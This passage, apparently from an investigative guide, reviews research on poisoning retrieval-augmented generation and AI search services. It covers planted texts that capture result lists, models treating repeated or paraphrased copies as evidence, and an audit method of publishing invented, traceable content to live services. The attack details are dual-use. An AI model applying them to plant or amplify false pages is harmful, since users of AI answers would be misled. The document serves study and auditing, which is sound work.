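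Five texts are about 0.0002% of that corpus, but the result list also had five places, and the planted texts took about 96% of them. Zou and colleagues repeated the test without the wording that matched each text to its question, leaving only the false statements. Exposure fell to 48% on Natural Questions and 36% on MS MARCO. It stayed at 99% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, so a false statement on the right subject was relevant enough there to be retrieved without the matching wording.

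Bulk content's share of the corpus is a poor predictor of its share of the result list, because almost none of the corpus competes for a place in the results for any given question. Texts about sea-level rise don't compete when the question is about vaccines, however many there are. If *n* bulk documents match the question well, they can take at most *n* of the *k* places in the list. When Zou and colleagues lengthened the list beyond five places, genuine texts filled the extra places and the attack succeeded less often.

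Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, varied the planted share of the corpus without changing the number of planted texts per query. They used two scientific collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents), and a list of ten results. In one condition they added five tailored texts for a single query at a time. In the other they added five for every query at once, which made the planted share over 200 times as large. They ranked with BM25 and with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compares texts by topic, somewhat as embeddings do.

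| Collection and ranker | Places taken, texts for one query only | Places taken, texts for all queries |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 5.0 (0.10% of corpus) | 6.2 (22% of corpus) |
| SciFact, LSA | 5.0 (0.10%) | 7.2 (22%) |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 4.3 (0.14%) | 5.5 (31%) |
| NFCorpus, LSA | 3.6 (0.14%) | 7.2 (31%) |

Under BM25 on SciFact, 1,495 extra texts gained just over one more place because they targeted other questions. Texts for other queries took more places under LSA, especially on NFCorpus, where they roughly doubled the total number of places taken. A ranker that matches by topic retrieves related texts that a word-matching one would mostly leave out.

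The same five texts made up 0.1% of the SciFact corpus, 10% of the 50 candidates that a combined BM25 and LSA search kept, and 50% of its final list. Someone who quoted only the first figure would miss the problem. A corpus audit is more useful if it counts the bulk documents that compete for each important query and compares that number with *k*.

Relevant documents can stay on the list even when planted texts take half of it. Under BM25 on SciFact, at least one relevant document remained on the list for 74% of queries with five planted texts, compared with 80% without them. The share fell to 55% when the planted texts for every query were present. The answering model therefore often receives both planted and genuine material, and the next section covers what it does with them.

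Publishers rarely know a user's exact words, but they may be able to reach the result list without them. On longer SciFact queries, texts built around two randomly chosen query words, a fifth of the usable ones, reached the combined search's list 40% of the time. Texts built around four reached it 90% of the time. Bulk publishing may therefore make sense as a way to cover many possible wordings with a few pages each. If so, the total number of pages is a poor measure of how much bulk content competes for any one query.

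A bigger corpus gives only modest protection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), tailored texts reached the top ten 86% of the time in a collection of 100,000 Wikipedia passages and 74% of the time in one of 21 million. The best-of-*n* calculation suggests a reason. Having 210 times as many genuine passages raises their expected best score by only about one standard deviation, and an attacker who adds more texts gains just as slowly.

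Combining rankers can help if the texts suit only one of them. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested 50 pairs of texts tuned to an embedding ranker, on a corpus of security questions. Both texts in a pair reached the top five in 38% of cases with the embedding ranker alone, and in none when BM25 also contributed to the score. Pairs tuned to both methods got through 20% to 44% of the time. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, however, all 25 pairs reached the list with or without BM25. Sung and colleagues' texts also got past a combined search easily, because they contained the query's words.

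Zou and colleagues' 97% success rate counts every response that contained the chosen wrong answer, even if the response rejected it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) reran the attack on newer models with one planted text per question. On HotpotQA, 60 of 100 responses from Llama-3-8B contained the wrong answer, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about nine more. With five planted texts, the wrong answer appeared in 96 responses, and in each case at least one of the texts was enough on its own to produce it. Planting five texts may therefore succeed partly because it gives five chances to include an effective one.

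### Whether rankers prefer machine-written text

Bulk content is now mostly machine-written, so a ranker that favors machine-written text would raise bulk content's exposure above the baseline even when the content is no better. Researchers call this source bias. They test for it by pairing each human passage with a machine rewrite of the same content, putting both in the pool, and checking which kind ranks higher. An unbiased ranker would split the top places evenly between the two.

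*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 embedding rankers preferred machine or human text on 14 datasets. Five of the rankers had been trained on large sets of queries and passages labelled as relevant. These favoured machine text on every dataset, though nine of the 70 results were not statistically significant. The effect was usually small. The median split of the top five places, calculated from the paper's results and weighted by rank, was about 54% machine to 46% human, and the most uneven was 67% to 33%. The other eight rankers had mixed preferences, and one strongly favoured human text on several datasets.

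The training data seems to cause the bias toward machine-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested an embedding ranker called Contriever before and after it was trained on MS MARCO's relevance labels. On a measure of how often a relevant passage came first, Contriever scored 27.7 for human passages and 22.7 for machine ones before this training, and 24.0 and 31.0 afterwards. Huang and colleagues found the same shift in all three rankers they trained this way.

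It is less clear why relevance labels would have this effect. Huang and colleagues point out that passages labelled relevant tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific in vocabulary than the rest, and that machine text differs from human text in the same two ways. A ranker could learn these traits as shortcuts. But fluency was only very weakly related to the rankers' scores, and Xion and Nejdl's test of the fluency explanation gave a near-chance result. The shortcut may involve some broader feature of style that neither measure captures.

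Language models used as rankers are a different case. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reported that models choosing between two descriptions of the same product or paper tend to pick the one a model wrote. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from that project and found that five models chose the machine version about 78% of the time for products, 61% for paper abstracts and 63% for films. He found no detectable extra preference for a model's own prose, with an estimate of 1.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A publisher would therefore gain little by writing with the same model that does the ranking rather than a different one.

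However, choosing the more appealing product description is a different task from judging relevance to a query. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model that judged relevance had no strong preference for machine rewrites over the human originals. The results of Yu and colleagues are also evidence against a strong general bias toward machine-written text. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of synthetic page, but as a ranker it gave one kind 80% of the list and the other almost nothing. Such a bias also can't explain the 81% under BM25, which only counts words.

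On the live web, machine-written articles seem to appear in search results and AI citations less often than their numbers would suggest. The marketing agency Graphite classified articles from the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that 14% of these articles were AI-generated, and 7% of those in first position. Among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, the share was 18%. By comparison, about half of new online articles are mainly AI-generated, a share that has held steady since early 2025, according to a later Graphite analysis in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

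The gap between AI articles' 14% share of search results and their 50% share of new articles overstates how much Google's ranking disfavors them. Google also draws on decades of older writing, nearly all of it human, and leaves out pages it never indexed. New sites also have little standing, regardless of who writes for them. The drop from 14% to 7% at the top of the results is better evidence because those articles had all reached the list already, though it could also reflect site standing. The detector wrongly flags about 4% of human articles, so the true share of AI articles in the results is probably closer to 10%.

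A more recent audit found shares in a similar range. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search services and ran the cited pages through a detector. It classed about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. They treat 16% as a lower bound, because the detector missed 31% of the articles in a test set from sites known for AI-written text. The 16% can also include pages that aren't bulk content, such as a clinic's only page on vaccines, drafted with a chatbot, so an auditor still has to check who published each page and how many similar pages they put out.

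## Test whether the answering model treats repetition as evidence

Copies that reach the result list do more damage if the answering model treats repetition as evidence. An investigator can test whether it does by writing result lists by hand and giving them directly to the model.

### How to build the test

The investigator keeps the question and the claim fixed and changes only the supporting documents. Suppose a garden centre's assistant is asked "Is Brackley weed powder safe for bees?", and the investigator has invented both the product and the claim that it is safe. Every version of the document list except the first has ten documents of about the same length.

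| Supporting documents | Filler on other subjects | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | What the model answers from training alone |
| One | Nine | The effect of a single document |
| Five exact copies of it | Five | Repeated text |
| Five paraphrased copies of it | Five | Apparent agreement in different words |
| Five independent documents | Five | Real agreement |

The investigator then runs the last four versions again with one filler document swapped for one that contradicts the claim.

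If the model accepts the claim more often when given five copies of a document than when given one, the difference is repetition bias. Five independent documents should raise acceptance more than five copies do. If they don't, the model is in effect counting pages without accounting for whether they are independent.

Preparing the independent documents takes the most care. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a useful rule, which is to trace each document's support for the claim back to its "evidence root", or original source. By that rule, two reporters who each gathered their own information about the same event count as independent.

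The filler is there because extra documents can change a model's answers even when they repeat nothing. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents in a prompt while keeping its total length constant. More documents lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 by up to 10%, while Qwen2 was unaffected. A test that only adds copies to a short prompt can't separate this effect from the effect of repetition.

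Each list should also be tested in several orders, so that every document comes first at least once. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found that models were more likely to keep their original answer when the document supporting it came first.

Asking the model which document convinced it is an unreliable substitute for this test. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B that on 200 questions, then removed the documents one at a time to see which mattered most. The model had named the right one in 26% of cases, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents per question.

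The model should be allowed to answer "unsure". An answer should count only if it endorses the claim, because Dahal and Xiong found that many answers mention a planted claim without endorsing it. The investigator then compares the answers question by question. If repetition has no effect, about as many answers will move away from the claim as towards it. A test with 150 questions has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect that moves 15% of answers towards the claim and 5% away from it.

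### Paraphrased copies on contested questions

Naphade's dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents found by searching Google for each side. For the repetition test, Naphade randomly chose 200 questions and recorded each model's answer without documents. Each model then received up to ten documents that all argued for the opposite answer. These were either distinct documents from the web or a GPT-4o model's paraphrases of a single document.

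| Model | Answers changed, distinct | Answers changed, paraphrased | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

In all four models, paraphrases of one document changed more answers than distinct documents did. With 200 questions, each percentage is uncertain by about six points, so the gap for any one model is weak evidence. The agreement among the four is more convincing, although they all answered the same questions.

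The last two columns give the average number of documents it took to change an answer, counting only the answers that changed. It took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases, and distinct documents also had more effect when the list held only one or two. With one document there is nothing to repeat, so the difference must come from the paraphrasing itself, which may make the original less persuasive. With two, the second distinct document may succeed where the first failed because it makes a new argument instead of repeating the first, as a paraphrase would.

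The reason paraphrases overtook distinct documents on longer lists is less clear. Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly, and suggests that the models confuse repetition with consensus. The dataset could also explain the result. The labelling models rated three quarters of its documents as arguing their side only weakly. The average question also has fewer than five documents on each side, so distinct documents may have run out while paraphrases could continue up to ten.

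The effect weakened when the list began with one document for each side. The models then changed far fewer answers and needed more documents before changing them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of adding paraphrases shrank faster than the effect of adding distinct documents. The smaller models were less consistent, and paraphrases sometimes still influenced them more than distinct documents did.

The rates near 70% come from lists containing only documents against the model's first answer. When Naphade gave the models all the documents on both sides of a question, only 10% to 21% of answers changed. Contested questions also have no agreed answer, so a changed answer is not necessarily worse.

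### Repetition against a better source

Copied claims often compete with a more reliable source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied such conflicts in 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two small tables about a fictional person, company or other entity. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two. Because the entity was fictional, the model could not know the answer from training.

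The team measured how far the probability of an answer moved once the tables carried the names of their sources:

$$\text{preference for A's source}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. The team averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

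Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could reverse that ranking. A second social media table might sway a model because it adds a second source, or because the same text appears twice. They set social media users against one government agency in three ways to separate these two explanations.

| What opposed the government table | Copies of the text | Sources | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
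| Two identical tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points |

The shift is the change from the same contest with one user and one table. Showing one user's table twice moved the answers nearly as much as showing it under two names, while adding a second name without repeating the text had little effect. A careful reader would be swayed more by a second user than by repeated text. Whenever the text appeared twice, all 13 models ended up favouring the social media version over the government's.

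Telling models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training a small model to ignore repetition worked better.

The models had little besides repetition to go on, because both values were equally plausible and they had to pick one without reasoning first. The repetition tests also had no "can't be answered" option. The team offered one in its tests of source preference, but most models seldom chose it. The shifts are therefore good evidence that these models respond to repeated text, but a poor guide to how often repetition would decide a real answer.

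Unequal support can also cause problems when every source is accurate. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called RAMDocs from ambiguous questions. For example, a good assistant asked when Michael Jordan was born gives one year for the basketball player and another for the professor of the same name. For 200 questions with two correct answers, the team provided one accurate document supporting one answer and one to three supporting the other. Llama 3.3 70B had to give both answers to be marked correct.

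Its accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model leaving out the answer with less support. The extra documents were separate passages from the web, so the experiment measures the effect of unequal support, not copying. Bulk content could still have the same effect on a small brand, which might be left out of an answer even if no page criticizes it.

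In a second experiment, each of the two correct answers had one supporting document, and the team added one to three documents that supported a false answer. Accuracy dropped by 46%. Some of that drop may be due to the first false document introducing the wrong answer rather than to later ones repeating it. Accuracy was higher in both experiments when separate copies of the model read one document each and then debated, but it still fell as the number of false documents grew.

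### When nothing contradicts the copies

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and a fourth colleague, 2026) removes the conflict. It uses questions about fictional events, which the four models tested could almost never answer without documents. The documents came in lists of up to five, made up of exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents of different genres (a news report, a social media post, a corporate text, an encyclopedia entry and a blog post). Each document was sufficient to answer the question, according to a check with GPT-4o.

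| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres | Encyclopedia entry alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% | 82.4% |

Copies and paraphrases barely changed the share of correct answers. The few significant changes were small and went in both directions. For example, the smallest model gained up to 3.7 points, while the 3B model lost 3.3 points with five copies. Models scored 12 to 25 points higher with five documents of different genres than with five copies, a relative gain of 17% to 47%.

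Ross and colleagues conclude that the variety of genres itself caused the gain, which persisted when they kept only 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's wording. In the last column of the table, however, an encyclopedia entry alone did nearly as well as all five genres together, and slightly better for Gemma, although those figures come from a somewhat different set of questions. Social media posts did worst, averaging 53% across the models. A list with all five genres always includes the encyclopedia entry, so a simpler possible explanation is that the models gained mainly from having one document that was easy to use. If so, the gain is not evidence that they give extra weight to independent sources.

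Ross and colleagues describe repetition in the experiment with government and social media tables as a tiebreaker between contradictory claims. If repetition mattered when claims conflict and added little otherwise, that would reconcile the results. But the documents on each of GroupQA's one-sided lists agreed with one another, so GroupQA fits this explanation only if the model's own first answer counts as one of the conflicting claims. Repetition also had less effect after Naphade added a document from the other side, although a tiebreaker should matter most when the documents disagree.

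Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a more direct test in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They gave four models news reports, attributed to invented outlets, that made false claims about invented people, and asked whether each claim was true or false. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the claim, and the models could not have known anything about the people. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 such claims.

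| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three rewordings | Three copies, one outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 0% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 61% |

Three copies from three outlets had a large effect on the two smaller models. For Llama, 52 of the 80 answers changed from false to true, and none changed from true to false. The tiebreaker account is therefore too narrow, because repetition can strongly affect answers even when there is no rival claim.

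Both teams tested Llama 3.2 3B, which makes the disagreement easier to resolve. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, five copies slightly lowered the model's share of correct answers, from 69.6% to 66.3%. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, five copies raised its acceptance of false claims from 6% to 55%. Neither prompt contained a rival claim, but the tasks differed. Ross and colleagues told the model to answer from the documents, so it only had to find the answer. A second copy of a passage is little help to a model that has misread the first. Metales and colleagues asked the model to decide whether a claim was true.

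Repetition seems to matter when a model must judge a claim or choose between claims, and to add little when it only has to find and report one. The two teams also used different prompts and builds of the model, so a single experiment that varied only the task would be better evidence. If the distinction holds, extra pages about the invented Apollo-9 wristband would affect the answer more when someone asks which wristband to buy than when someone asks what the Apollo-9 can do.

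The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro depend on how the question is asked. When the model could answer only "true" or "false", 22 answers changed to true after three copies and 12 changed to false. An imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. When the model could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of claims after one report, 59% after three copies, and 100% after three rewordings. That increase is far too large to be chance. The forced choice had hidden most of the effect because the model already answered "true" to so many claims after a single report.

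Rewordings matter more than exact copies in practice because sellers of bulk content seldom post the same text twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim presented in three different wordings. Llama 3.2, by contrast, accepted claims twice as often when they were repeated verbatim as when they were reworded. An investigator who tested only one form could therefore miss a model's vulnerability to the other.

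Outlet names also matter. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, although every model in Schuster and colleagues' test, including Llama, favoured a table that the same user had posted twice. The test should also vary the number of copies, because both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The longer prompt didn't cause phi4's drop, since phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

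Metales and colleagues also tested whether a model would count sources correctly when a note told it that all three copies were reprints of one wire story. A model that did so would treat the copies like a single report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted single reports 64% of the time. With the note, it accepted none, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning. The note barely affected Llama and phi4.

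### Pages written from a model's own answers

Bulk content can also repeat what a model has already said. For example, someone asks a chatbot for the best video games and posts the reply as an article, which the chatbot later retrieves. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop for 1,019 questions in *RAG Collapse*. Both work for Graphite, the marketing agency whose counts of AI-written articles appeared earlier. Graphite sells advice on visibility in AI answers.

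Each run began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. The model answered ten times from those pages, then turned one or more of its answers into articles for the next round. In one version, the new articles replaced all the pages every round. In another, they replaced one page per round, and in the most realistic version, they joined a pool of pages that the system searched. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two variants of GPT-5.2.

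By the last round, 1,216 of the 1,528 runs (79.6%) had uniform answers. For questions that compare products, places or people, "uniform" means that all ten answers named the same ones. For other questions, it means that GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. Based on the paper's figures for each group, only about 8% of the runs had uniform answers at the start. The answers did not converge in a control without self-written articles.

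Repetition was probably not the main cause of the uniform answers. In the round after a single self-written article joined the list, the answers to 23% of the comparison questions were already uniform, compared with 29% when all ten pages were self-written. The models also cited self-written articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones.

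Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own answers. When they compared only pages that GPT-5.2 had given top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, models still cited their own articles 2.9 times as often as other pages. But Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own prose in choices between product descriptions, so style may not be the reason. Each article was also first written to answer the same question the model was later asked, which could make it useful to any model. Testing whether one model favours another's articles would help to separate these explanations, but Druck and Smith did not do this.

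They did measure how often answers named a product or place as more of the ten pages mentioned it. The share of answers naming it rose until about five pages mentioned it, after which further mentions added little. Well-known names probably appear on more pages and are also more familiar to the model, so this pattern doesn't establish that the extra pages caused the increase. It does suggest that a publisher would gain little from being mentioned on more than about five of the ten pages.

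The answers became narrower in the simulations. Even products and places that all ten of the first answers had named were missing by the end in about 7% to 10% of cases. The simulations did not measure whether the answers became less accurate, and uniform answers are not necessarily wrong. The search version probably overstates how quickly answers would narrow on the web, because only self-written articles joined its pool.

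Graphite has a commercial interest in finding that one page can take over an answer, because it helps clients write such pages. Most of the questions were comparison questions, which *AI Search Collapse* describes as the kind that marketers target, and some of these came from Graphite's own tool for tracking prompts. Graphite has published the raw data, so others can check the counts.

### How far the results apply to current models

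All the models in these experiments came out in 2025 or earlier. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) includes a newer one, GPT-6.1 Sol, but it concerns which page should get the credit when several contain the same fact, not whether repetition persuades a model. It does show how often a search returns the same fact more than once. On 48 questions whose answer appeared on more than one page of a long document, about half of the searches for five pages retrieved both the page marked as the source and a page with a copy of the fact.

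Larger models may change their answers less in response to documents. Naphade's trend line for ten Llama and Qwen models implies that a model with 70 billion parameters shifts its answers about a third less than one with 1 billion. However, size explained less than half of the variation, and closely related models can differ widely. After one report, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the invented claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64%. An operator therefore needs to test the model in use, and test again after every upgrade.

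Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no repetition bias in the true-or-false test, but only because it already accepted the claim after a single report. Removing copies would do little for a system built on such a model, since one false page on the list is enough. Removing copies before they reach the prompt should help much more with a model like phi4, which rarely accepted a claim from one document but did so more often as copies were added.

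## Measure the effect on a live AI search service

Hand-written result lists can show how a model treats the documents it receives, but not whether a live service would retrieve them. An outside auditor can test this by publishing something traceable, asking the service about it, and checking whether it appears in the answers.

Liu and colleagues, the Fudan team that made the $14 purchase, also ran larger experiments with posts of their own. In March 2026 they recorded which sites ten AI search services (six Chinese and four American) cited most, and in April they began posting invented material on some of those sites.

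### Plant something harmless and traceable

An invented subject works best, because no other page can be the source of a service's answers about it. The Fudan team's main example was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduces bubbles in fuel tanks in near-weightless conditions. Few people will ever ask about it, and believing in it is unlikely to harm anyone's health or finances.

Before publishing anything, the auditor checks that the subject is unknown. The team asked all ten services about each invented subject and searched the web. It accepted a subject only if fewer than 5% of the services made a specific factual claim about it, which with ten services meant none.

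The auditor then puts markers in the articles. For the protocol, these included an invented institute, a report number and a claimed improvement of 94.7%. A figure like 94.7% works better than a round one because a model is less likely to produce it by chance. The subject's name is a poor marker because the answer may repeat it from the question.

After publication, the auditor asks each service the same questions every day, with memory features off. The team used five questions per topic. Those about the protocol moved from what it is to how it compares with alternatives. Repeating the questions helps distinguish random variation from real change over time. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) separated the two by running prompts on four services daily for about 45 days and sending repeated prompts at the same time on one day. Differences among simultaneous answers are random variation, so only larger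 differences between days suggest a real change.

It also helps to ask about a second invented subject on which nobody has published anything. AI services sometimes make up details unprompted, and without this baseline an auditor could blame planted pages for errors the service would have made anyway. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, invented a maker of luxury paperweights and put 56 leading questions to eight AI products. Perplexity failed about 40% of them when the company's own website was the only source, partly because it confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi.

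### Count citations and markers separately

Liu and colleagues calculated two rates:

$$\text{citation rate}=\frac{\text{answers that cite at least one planted post}}{\text{all answers collected}}$$

$$\text{marker rate}=\frac{\text{answers that contain at least one marker}}{\text{all answers collected}}$$

The citation rate and the marker rate can differ widely. From the day Perplexity first cited the protocol articles, it cited them in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. Doubao cited them in 30 of 35 answers and repeated a marker in 23. The marker rate is better evidence that planted claims reached the text people read.

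The auditor also needs to decide what counts as a citation before the test begins. *User First Intelligence* (2026) applied two definitions to Google's AI Overviews and got counts that differed by a factor of up to 2.9.

In the main experiment, the team published nine posts on each of three topics and collected 1,004 answers over seven days. Of these, 176 cited a post (17.5%) and 75 contained a marker (7.5%). To show the uncertainty in such a rate, the team used the Wilson interval. With $\hat p=176/1004$, $n=1004$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

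$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}=0.177\pm 0.024$$

or 15.3% to 20.0%.

This interval is too narrow for predicting what would happen with other topics. The formula treats the 1,004 answers as independent, but they came from only three topics and the same few questions, repeated daily. A second experiment by the same team, on ten more invented topics with three posts and 210 answers each, shows how much this matters. Overall, 32.4% of the answers cited a post, with a Wilson interval of 30.4% to 34.4%, but the rates for individual topics ran from 0% to 58%. Treating each topic as one observation gives an interval of about 21% to 44%, nearly six times as wide.

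The topic that scored 0% was a scented storage box. The team's inspection suggests that the services misread or rewrote its name, so they never found the posts. An auditor can reduce this risk by first checking that the services search for the exact name.

### One post or twenty

For the volume test, the team made up six pieces of futuristic equipment, such as a powered backpack and a brain implant. It published one to 20 articles about each on a single often-cited site, then counted how many times the ten services cited the articles.

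| Posts | Citations | Citations per post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

Twenty posts received 5.3 times as many citations as one, so citations per post fell from 24 to 6.4. The comparison is flawed because each row covers a different topic, with posts published at a different time. In the ten-topic experiment, where every topic had three posts, the most successful topic had 2.6 times as many citing answers as the least successful one that had any. The increase from 24 citations to 61 is about that large, so the difference in topic, a backpack versus a helmet, could explain all of it.

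The overall rise is harder to explain by chance. If the number of posts had no effect and the topics differed only at random, the six totals would have a 1 in 720 chance of being in ascending order. But the rise could still be due to timing if, for example, the larger sets went up later, when the services were citing that site more often in general. More posts probably did bring more citations, but the experiment can't establish how many more.

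More citations also don't necessarily mean that more answers used the material, because a single answer could cite all twenty posts when there are twenty to cite. The total may depend heavily on Grok, which averaged 52 citations per question in the team's earlier survey, while Qwen gave fewer than seven. In the volume test, Grok's count rose at every step, while the counts for Doubao and Baidu's Wenxin peaked at 15 posts. Google's AI search cited only the smallest sets. Qwen and ChatGPT cited nothing, so an auditor concerned with ChatGPT would learn little from the combined total.

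The posts also had no competition, because nobody else had written about the equipment. The test therefore measured how volume affects citations in a data void, not whether quantity can displace better material.

### The effect of the site

The team next compared sites. It wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations, matched in structure, length, timing and headings. It published one article in each pair on a site that the services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The two articles made conflicting claims, so the team could tell from an answer which one a service had used.

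In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear. If both articles in a pair were equally likely to appear first, this would happen once in 32 tries.

The team then added articles to the rarely cited sites until one of the ten services cited or repeated at least one article. This took 20 articles on the most successful site. After a week, the services had not cited any of the 40 articles on the least successful site, which was self-hosted.

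In these tests, a site's standing with the services mattered far more than the number of posts on it. But the factor of 20 can't be applied generally. The services may have indexed earlier articles while later ones were still being published, and a week may be too short to test a new site. The tests also measured only a first appearance on any service, so they don't show how many posts it would take to match the often-cited site's continuing exposure.

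How often a service cites a site may depend partly on who owns the site. Three of the Chinese services cited sites belonging to their own parent companies between 6 and 14 times as often as the other services did. Easier access to a sister company's pages could explain this just as well as a judgement of quality could. An investigator with a list of a thousand suspect pages should therefore sort it by site first and check how often the service cites each site, because a few dozen pages on one site may matter more than all the rest.

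### Subjects that people already write about

The posts faced different amounts of competition on the three topics in the main experiment. Nobody else had written about the first topic, the protocol. The second was an invented ergonomic keyboard, which had to compete with real keyboards when someone asked what to buy. The third was a familiar question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years.

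| Topic | Services that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

These percentages include a service only from the day it first cited a post on that topic and leave out services that never did, which makes the difference between topics look smaller than it was. If each topic accounted for a third of the 1,004 answers, the citation rates across all services were about 39%, 9% and 5%. The protocol's rate was then about eight times that of the programmer question, rather than three times.

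The pattern fits the idea that existing coverage makes a query harder to influence. But the team tested only one topic of each kind, so it couldn't separate the effect of coverage from other differences between the topics and questions. The ten-topic experiment helps a little. Only one of its ten invented topics, the misread storage box, fell below 5%, which suggests the programmer question was harder to influence than a typical invented topic. Markers appeared in only about 1% of all the answers to that question, so the nine posts had almost no visible effect on what people would read. Nine thousand posts might have more effect, but nobody has tested that.

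### After the posts are gone

The team asked the questions daily for 15 days and deleted all 27 posts after the measurements on day 11. Citations then fell but did not stop. Doubao, which had cited the protocol from the first day, still cited the deleted posts on days 12 to 15. Citations of the posts about programmers had ended by day 12, while citations of the keyboard posts shifted from Qwen to Doubao and Yuanbao, Tencent's service.

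The services had probably kept stored copies or not yet refreshed their indexes. An auditor who finds a dead link in an answer therefore shouldn't assume the service invented the page. Anyone who gets a false page taken down should keep checking the answers afterward. Four days is too short to establish how long deleted material keeps appearing in answers. The team left no posts online for comparison, so some of the fall might have happened without the deletion.

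### A better volume test

A better test would use several topics of one type, such as invented household gadgets, for each number of posts. The auditor would randomly assign each gadget one post or ten, publish both groups on the same site over the same days, and ask matching questions on the same schedule. The auditor would then report, for each service, the share of answers that cite any post or contain a marker.

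In the ten-topic experiment, citation rates had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between topics. If citation rates vary as much between gadgets, a test needs about 11 gadgets per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, and about 40 per group for a 10-point difference. Asking more questions about each gadget would not make up for having too few gadgets.

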